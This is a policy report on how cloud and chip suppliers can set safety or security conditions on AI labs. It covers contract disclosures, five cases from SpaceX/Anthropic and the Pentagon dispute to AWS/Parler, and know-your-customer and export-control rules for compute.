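Securities filings disclose only some terms of cloud contracts. CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus described a contract under which OpenAI would pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. Nebius reported a $17.4 billion agreement with Microsoft that September, and the data-centre company IREN reported a $9.7 billion agreement with Microsoft in November. The companies' summaries of these deals cover price, delivery and termination, including Microsoft's right to end its contract if IREN missed its delivery dates, but don't mention safety tests.

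Companies only have to disclose terms that are material to investors, and US rules let them black out sensitive parts of the contracts they file, so a modest reporting duty could easily go unmentioned. A clause that let the supplier halt a multi-billion-dollar contract after a failed safety test would be harder to leave out, since lenders and shareholders would want to know about it. The absence of such clauses from public disclosures is therefore some evidence that they are rare in the biggest deals, but it is weak evidence about small labs, whose contracts are seldom large enough for a company like Google to disclose.

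Labs may not be free to disclose safety conditions or suspensions themselves. AWS's standard agreement forbids customers to make public statements about the agreement or their use of its services. A small lab that AWS had suspended over safety, or that had agreed to extra tests, would need AWS's permission to say so publicly.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows that companies can agree to contract terms that depend on what a model can do. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work. An independent panel of experts had to verify any such claim by OpenAI. The AGI term governed how the companies shared money and technology, and didn't make access to computing power depend on safety. Musk's public condition on Anthropic's lease comes closer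 to doing so, but he announced it outside the contract.

### Suppliers' own safety frameworks

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each sell or rent computing power to other labs. All four have frontier safety frameworks, but these apply to the companies' own models.

The safety frameworks and risk assessments of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia cover the models these companies build themselves. Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, commits it not to release a frontier model it has developed if the model crosses certain danger thresholds and lacks adequate safeguards. Microsoft's, from the same month, sets out how the company checks its most capable models for abilities such as helping to make weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, lists abilities that call for stronger security and a safety review of Google's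 models. Amazon had already taken this approach in 2023, when it answered a question about dangerous abilities in its *AI Safety Summit* submission by describing how it evaluated its Titan models.

Two similar models trained on the same kind of chip can therefore face very different safety requirements. Google's framework requires tests for dangerous abilities if Google trains a Gemini model on its TPUs, but requires nothing if Safe Superintelligence trains an equally capable model on them. Safe Superintelligence has no published framework of its own.

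Suppliers have understandable reasons not to test their customers' models. Google can test Gemini because it has the weights, but it has promised not to look at its customers' data. Many labs would also refuse to let a competitor examine an unreleased model. But a supplier could extend its framework to customers without testing their models, for example by asking large customers whether they have a framework and who checks it. None of the four suppliers is known to require this of the labs it supplies.

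The table compares the standard terms of the four largest sellers of general cloud services. Dates are those of the versions described above.

| Clause | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Customer agreement June 2026; service terms May 2026; acceptable use July 2021; AI policy January 2025 | Acceptable use June 2026; suspension and high-risk terms as of 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
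| Bans training a dangerous model | No | No | No | No |
| Requires safety tests | For consequential decisions made with its AI services, and for its tool for payments by AI agents | Not in its acceptable-use policy | For applications built on models it hosts | None known |
| Notice before suspension | Can suspend as soon as it gives notice | Usually 24 hours to fix a breach; none in an emergency | Reasonable notice unless urgent | Where practicable |
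| Access to customer data | Only to provide the service or obey the law | Broadly similar | Broadly similar | Limited by contract |
| Export controls | Customer must comply | Customer must comply | Customer must comply | Customer must comply |
| Ban on competing models | Only for output of its AI services | Only for its AI services | Only for its AI services | Bans products that compete with Oracle |
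| Own safety framework covers customers' models | No | No | No | No framework known |

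## What happened when compute supply was used as leverage?

No supplier has publicly cut off a frontier lab over safety, although most standard contracts would give it some way to do so. The nearest evidence comes from five cases between 2021 and 2026. Two involve Anthropic, which is far larger than a small frontier lab but has the best-documented disputes. In the third, Microsoft attached security conditions to investment and chips for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In the other two, which were unrelated to AI training, Amazon suspended the social network Parler in 2021 and Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

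### SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026

SpaceX gained leverage over Anthropic on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would use all of the Colossus 1 data centre. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the X posts in which Musk explained why he had agreed. Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning how they try to make Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", and could "reclaim the compute" from any customer whose AI did things that "harm humanity".

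Musk therefore described two conditions, a check before supply and a continuing condition afterwards. The check seems to have been about a week of conversations, and he published no criteria for it. He also had commercial reasons to approve. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips.

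Musk didn't say who would judge whether the continuing condition was met. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The wording could cover a terrorist attack planned with Claude's help, but also a political answer that Musk dislikes. Musk has a conflict of interest because his company sells a competing model, and he had spent two years calling Anthropic "Misanthropic".

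SpaceX's registration statement, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, sets the price of the deal at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. The lease could therefore run until May 2029 or end after about 180 days. Musk was describing the shorter period when he called the deal a 180-day lease in late May.

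According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk said the lease was short because SpaceX might need the chips. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" and gave no safety reason for the short term.

SpaceX doesn't need to show harm to humanity to end its contracts with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June that either side could use the exit right "without adverse contractual consequences", while explaining why SpaceX hadn't filed the contracts publicly. Neither company has confirmed that the contracts mention harm to humanity, and the terms that both have disclosed to investors don't include it. Anthropic's investors would want to know if SpaceX could immediately take back chips worth billions of dollars a year on Musk's judgment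 alone, so the condition probably exists only in his posts.

The deal has since grown. In late September, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, put its maximum value at $84.5 billion. Anthropic's own registration statement of 26 October put the maximum at $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That monthly rate is two and a half times the one in the June prospectus.

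The earliest date for giving notice also moved later. There are now two agreements, and neither side can give notice under the first until January 2027 or under the second until March 2027. SpaceX couldn't use the clause to take back any chips before about April 2027. If Claude did something terrible in December 2026, SpaceX would therefore have to wait about four months to take back chips this way, though its lawyers might find a faster route in unpublished parts of the contracts.

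Both sides would lose a lot if the deal ended. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. That gives SpaceX a strong reason to decide that this customer isn't harming humanity. PitchBook (2026) estimated, before the deal grew, that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, equal to between two and a half and four months of the original rent.

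SpaceX has not publicly reclaimed any chips or announced any review of Claude's behaviour. Musk isn't known to have set a public safety condition for Reflection or Google, which also rent from SpaceX under 90-day exit clauses.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The Pentagon is a customer of most of the companies that sell compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and SpaceX launches military satellites. An order forcing those companies to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic could have cut off nearly all of Anthropic's compute.

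The Pentagon's condition was that Anthropic remove limits on how the military used Claude, which is the reverse of a safety condition. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

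On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then posted on X that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

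Hegseth judged the case himself. His department's only written analysis was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after his post. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Anthropic knew about the threat but had no chance to answer the case against it. It received a formal letter on 4 March, with 30 days to appeal, and saw the memo only after it had sued. Hegseth gave his own department up to six months to replace Claude, but the ban on contractors allowed no transition period.

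The law behind the letter is much narrower than the post. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security computer systems, including some equipment that contractors provide for them, if an adversary might sabotage those systems. It doesn't let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. A cloud company could have kept Claude out of everything it sold to the Pentagon and still rented Anthropic any number of chips.

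In court the government did not defend the wider ban and conceded that no law authorised it. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order such a ban. At an earlier hearing, however, they had refused to accept an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the department could have enforced the ban without legal power by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it.

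Microsoft, Google and Amazon said in early March that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, and none of them announced a cut in Anthropic's compute. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade groups, one of which includes Amazon and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The companies had to hold out for only 27 days after Hegseth's post, until Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. About six weeks later SpaceX, a major military contractor, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which it probably could not have done if the ban had still been in force. It is hard to know what Amazon or Google would have done if the pressure had lasted a year.

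Other companies were more nervous. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for non-military work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration.

The courts have since split. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and misused section 3252. She noted that the department could still choose another AI supplier.

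Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, section 4713 of Title 41, and Anthropic (2026) challenged that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for its view that using Claude in its systems, whether "by the Department or its contractors", was a security risk. The majority worried that heavily restricted models might shut down without warning during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

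That ruling covers Claude's place in the Pentagon's supply chain. It doesn't revive the ban on all other business, so Anthropic's cloud suppliers can still sell to the company. But attorneys at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, suggest that contractors go further than the ruling requires and assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Jones (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association expressed concern about the decision.

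On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

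Anthropic was also a supplier in this dispute, and its two limits were much more specific than anything Musk wrote. It still couldn't enforce them technically, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, or change or switch off a model after handing it over. The limits were promises in a contract, and the customer was powerful enough to retaliate. A cloud company with large military contracts might hesitate to set conditions of its own.

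### Microsoft and G42, 2024

In the G42 case, the supplier set its conditions before delivering the chips. G42 builds data centres and AI models. American officials distrusted it because it had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024, the chair of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42.

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement, the first of its kind, that gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible development.

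Microsoft and the US government shared leverage over the Emirati AI company G42. Microsoft had the money and the cloud services, but it needed Commerce Department licences to send advanced chips to the Emirates. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In a Reuters interview in May 2024, Microsoft president Brad Smith described rules for checking who was using Microsoft's technology and a ban on Chinese companies using it to train AI models. Microsoft was also designing a separately locked part of the data centre for chips and model weights, which it called a "vault within a vault".

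The companies have not published the agreement, so it isn't clear who decides whether G42 has broken it or how much warning G42 would get. According to Reuters, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so Washington would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Separately, the Commerce Department can refuse the next licence.

Smith gave Microsoft's account of the results in a November 2025 blog post. He wrote that licences obtained under the Biden administration had let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, and that in September 2025 the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, directly to G42.

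Neither Microsoft nor the US government has publicly accused G42 of a breach. The G42 case is the best example of conditions on compute changing a customer's behaviour, though Microsoft was not solely responsible for the change. G42 had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was already phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. The conditions also covered theft, Chinese access and misuse, but the terms that Microsoft and Reuters described did not include testing G42's own models for dangerous abilities.

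### Amazon and Parler, 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS said that Parler was breaching AWS's terms by failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples over the previous weeks.

Acting on its own judgment, AWS told Parler on the evening of Saturday 9 January that the site posed "a very real risk to public safety" and that AWS would suspend its account just before midnight on Sunday. Parler had about 30 hours to move. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help with the transfer.

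Parler sued on 11 January. It argued that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, and that Amazon was favouring Twitter, which had signed a deal with AWS a few weeks earlier. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found the evidence of favouritism very thin and noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. She also thought AWS was likely to win its argument that a customer in breach wasn't entitled to the 30 days' notice.

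Parler came back online on 15 February with a much smaller hosting company, after five weeks offline. It took that long partly because other hosts didn't want it, even though the site could run on ordinary servers.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

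Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the investigators had not looked at the customer's content. They relied on Microsoft's own records, which showed the ministry's use of AI services and the amount of storage it used in the Netherlands.

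An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft admitted then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. It looked again only after a newspaper published a report based on inside sources.

Microsoft informed the ministry shortly before Smith's announcement. There was no public appeal, but press coverage had already given the unit plenty of warning. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft ended its own involvement, but the surveillance may have continued elsewhere.

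### Vagueness, speed and who decides

| Case | Who held the lever | Condition | Who judged it | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic | SpaceX | Claude must not "harm humanity" | Presumably Musk | 90 days, starting in January 2027 at the earliest | SpaceX rented out more chips |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | The Pentagon, through its contractors | Allow "all lawful uses" of Claude | Hegseth | Three-day ultimatum, then an immediate ban | Court blocked the contractor ban after 27 days; Pentagon can still exclude Claude |
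| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft and the US government | Security, customer checks, no Chinese equipment | Commerce Department for licences; arbitrators for penalties | Undisclosed | Chips arrived under licence |
| Amazon and Parler | AWS | Remove posts encouraging violence | AWS | About 30 hours | Parler was offline for five weeks |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft, with an outside law firm | 50 days from press report to announcement | Some services ended; data had already moved |

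The two cloud companies that acted had evidence of a specific kind of misconduct. AWS could point to public posts, and Microsoft could check its own billing records without opening the customer's files. Musk's condition is undefined and no obvious kind of evidence applies to it, so Anthropic would find it very hard to show that it had complied.

A threat can also have effects beyond its legal force. Hegseth's ban had no legal basis, but customers with no military work reacted to it anyway, and some contractors may now drop Claude entirely because of a ruling that doesn't require them to. If a supplier announced a vague safety condition, a lab's investors and lenders might react the same way, even if the supplier never enforced it.

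AWS acted against Parler in about 30 hours. That would be quick enough to interrupt almost any large training run, but it left Parler no time to find another host. Microsoft took 50 days to investigate Unit 8200, which left in the meantime. Unit 8200 could leave because it was moving stored data. A lab in the middle of a training run would need a new cluster, so it would have less chance to escape than Unit 8200 had, though a slow process would still hurt it less than a fast one.

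The Pentagon case shows the harm in acting without hearing from the lab. Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic later gave the court detailed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The department then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

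In four of the cases, the party that could cut off supply also decided, or would have decided, whether the customer had met the condition. Most of these parties had other interests at stake. Musk competes with Anthropic, Michael was bargaining with it, and Amazon had just signed up one of Parler's rivals. Microsoft faced protests from its employees over its work for Israel, which gave it a reason to act but also a reason to bring in outside lawyers first. Only the G42 agreement is known to name an outside body that could settle a dispute.

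Courts reviewed the decisions only when the customer sued, after the damage had started. Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after filing, with help from a large legal team and dozens of supporting briefs. A small frontier lab could probably find lawyers, but if its only supplier had obeyed Hegseth's ban, it would have spent 27 days without a cluster, and the supplier might have rented the chips to someone else by then.

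## What do know-your-customer rules require of suppliers?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a supplier to verify who a customer is and what the service is for, and it usually specifies which customers to report or refuse. The supplier therefore has less of the job of judging customers. In most disputes over compute so far, the party that could cut off supply also judged the customer.

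Banks have followed know-your-customer rules for decades, and since 2023 researchers and legislators have tried to extend them to AI compute. The versions now in force are American export rules that require screening customers by the country where their parent company is based. No rule known to be in force in the United States, the European Union or the UK requires suppliers to check whether a lab trains its models safely.

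### How banks do it

American banks must identify each customer, assess how risky the customer is, and examine the riskier ones more closely. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. The bank must also monitor the account and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. It doesn't need to prove a crime before reporting, and it can often keep serving the customer after it reports.

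These duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws. Their history holds some warnings for anyone who wants to copy them. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

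Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller deposits. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, nearly 180 times FinCEN's 2024 budget. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, so it may be too high. But banks have to check millions of customers, while very few companies rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

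### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government impose know-your-customer duties on companies that provide AI compute. They mainly had cloud companies in mind, and left open whether the scheme should also cover hardware sellers and companies that train models on their own chips.

Egan and Heim suggested that the duties start at a compute threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if new methods let labs do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

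Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 18,000 B200s could do that many in 13 days. Egan and Heim suggest that suppliers set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which would go off after about 6 and 10 days on this cluster. After the second warning, the supplier would have less than three days to finish its checks, and it would have to cut off a customer that reached the threshold before they were complete.

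In practice a supplier would rarely face that deadline. Customers who want thousands of linked chips have to negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim expected nearly all of them to be either far below the threshold or far above it from the start. The 2026 deals fit this expectation. Reflection, for example, signed a contract for three and a half years, so SpaceX could check the company before providing any computing power.

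The checks themselves follow the banking model. Under the scheme, a supplier might have to:

- collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members;
- identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it, with their nationality, date of birth and an official identity number;
- verify these details against government registries;
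- ask in general terms what the compute is for, and who the sub-tenants are if the customer sublets it;
- watch for orders or patterns of use that don't fit the stated purpose;
- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

A lab would have most of this ready, because its bank has already asked for it.

The government would also define "high-risk" profiles, and suppliers would report any customer who matched one. Most of the suggested warning signs concern nationality or money. They include being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology), having directors or owners with strong ties to a country of concern, sending large amounts of data to or from such a country, and having an unclear source of funding. Only one sign, a request for much more compute than the leading models need, relates to the model. It would flag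 any ambitious lab, including a reckless newcomer.

After a red flag, the government would decide how to respond, and could direct the supplier to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Suppliers that deliberately ignored their duties would face penalties. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run this system, and suggested cash rewards for employees who reported violations.

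Only one part of the scheme dealt with safety. In July 2023 seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test and secure their models. If the government made those promises mandatory, suppliers could ask a lab to confirm that it followed them before giving it access to computing power. The scheme could therefore enforce a safety standard only after somebody else had written one.

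Egan and Heim acknowledged that a customer could copy the bank depositors and divide a project among several suppliers. Suppliers could detect this by sharing customer information, but competitors who do so may break antitrust law. Customers could also hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

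They also argued against banning Chinese companies from American clouds altogether. A supplier can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but it can't take back a chip it has exported. A ban would give up that control, lose American companies business, and push China to build its own alternatives. They preferred to monitor customers first and restrict specific ones later.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

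The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed its own know-your-customer rule on 29 January 2024. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal carried out an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers.

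Each company would have needed a written customer identification programme suited to its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. It would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses the customer used. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* says companies would also have had to audit these programmes and would have faced civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

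The proposal also covered AI, based on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Cloud companies and their resellers would have had to report any deal that let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would have set the technical definition of such a model later.

Industry objected mainly to the rule's breadth. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) was vague enough to cover almost anything online that accepts user input. It also saw no real evidence that the checks would work. ITIF, a Washington think tank, shared the department's goal but thought the measures would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

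The other difficulty was privacy. A hosting company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, so a rule about foreigners would in practice have ended anonymous hosting for Americans too. This usual civil-liberties objection to identity checks is serious when the customer is a dissident renting a cheap server. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only to customers renting thousands of AI chips, because nobody rents that many anonymously.

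American cloud companies have no duties under the proposal today. The department appears never to have finished the rule, though there is no public sign that it formally withdrew it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place, so the department could in principle still revive them.

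### California's cluster rules

California's SB 1047 was the only American bill to come close to giving suppliers a safety role. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Most of the bill dealt with developers, but one section covered anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as machines with fast links between them and a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. On 16-bit numbers that is about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

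1. find out who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the compute;
2. assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model;
3. repeat the check each time the customer used that much compute again;
4. log the internet addresses and times of access, and keep records for seven years for the state's attorney general;
5. be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run its models.

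SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have qualified easily, and Reflection's cluster there is probably large enough to train a covered model. SpaceX would therefore have had to identify Reflection, ask about its plans and keep a working off switch. It isn't clear how far California could have enforced this against a data centre in Memphis.

The bill required suppliers to be able to shut a customer down but gave no instructions about when to do it. Suppliers also had to find out whether a customer was training a large model, but they did not have to ask about its safety tests, which the bill left to the developer and the state. Even so, these requirements applied to American and foreign customers alike and depended on the size of the model, which makes them the clearest example so far of know-your-customer checks for safety.

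In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill's focus on the largest models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the cluster rules. SB 53, which California passed a year later, imposes duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

### Export rules, 2025 and 2026

The safety version failed, but the nationality version moved into export control. In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with generous exceptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. Data-centre companies could have avoided the caps by meeting security standards. The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

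Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS has since formally rescinded the rule.

BIS added a smaller KYC duty in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would deny. One condition of these licences is a KYC procedure to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

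Export controls still left a large gap because they didn't cover renting. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export. A Chinese lab that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Japan.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese lab's Singapore subsidiary.

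Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 5,000 B200s:

1. The exporter has to ask who will use them and who owns those customers.
2. If it learns that a Chinese-owned lab will rent more than the permitted amount, it must apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
3. If the data centre signs the Chinese customer only after delivery, the data centre must get the licence itself.
4. If it was already serving such a customer when the rule came out, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

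In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and a company can't escape the rule by refusing to look. The rule therefore works as a KYC duty, although it is written as a control on shipments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the duty on overseas data centres as simply identifying their end users.

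The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the seller files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

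The licence is for moving chips abroad, so the rule seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes its target as overseas data centres. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access, and ABC News reports that the bill has passed the House.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means

"Significant" compute means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses to decide which chips need a licence. The formula is:

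TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing, and the chip's highest result across all bit lengths is the one that counts.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758, so it is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, as commonly described. A data centre with newer chips needs fewer to reach the threshold.

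| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

This is a small amount by frontier standards. At August's median on-demand price, 758 H100s would rent for about $1.9 million a month. Doing useful work at 44 percent of peak, they would take more than nine years to reach 10^26 operations and nearly a year to reach 10^25. A cluster of 18,000 B200s has 54 times the threshold's TPP.

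The threshold still allows some large training runs. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. That cluster was 2.7 times the new threshold, but the run took only about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a lab with 758 chips could repeat it in about five months instead of two.

The BIS threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations. The BIS threshold is easier to apply because the data centre operator knows this amount when it signs the contract. It also covers companies that only run finished models, as BIS intended.

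The obvious way to avoid the limit is to split rentals across data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data as a single system. On that reading, a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and use them for experiments or for serving users. But a big training run needs one tightly linked cluster, so the rule should be hardest to evade for big training runs, the use that matters most to BIS.

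### What it may do to Chinese labs

The best estimates of the effect come from unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They say Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab that normally releases a major model every six months, expects the time between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because BIS may still grant some licences.

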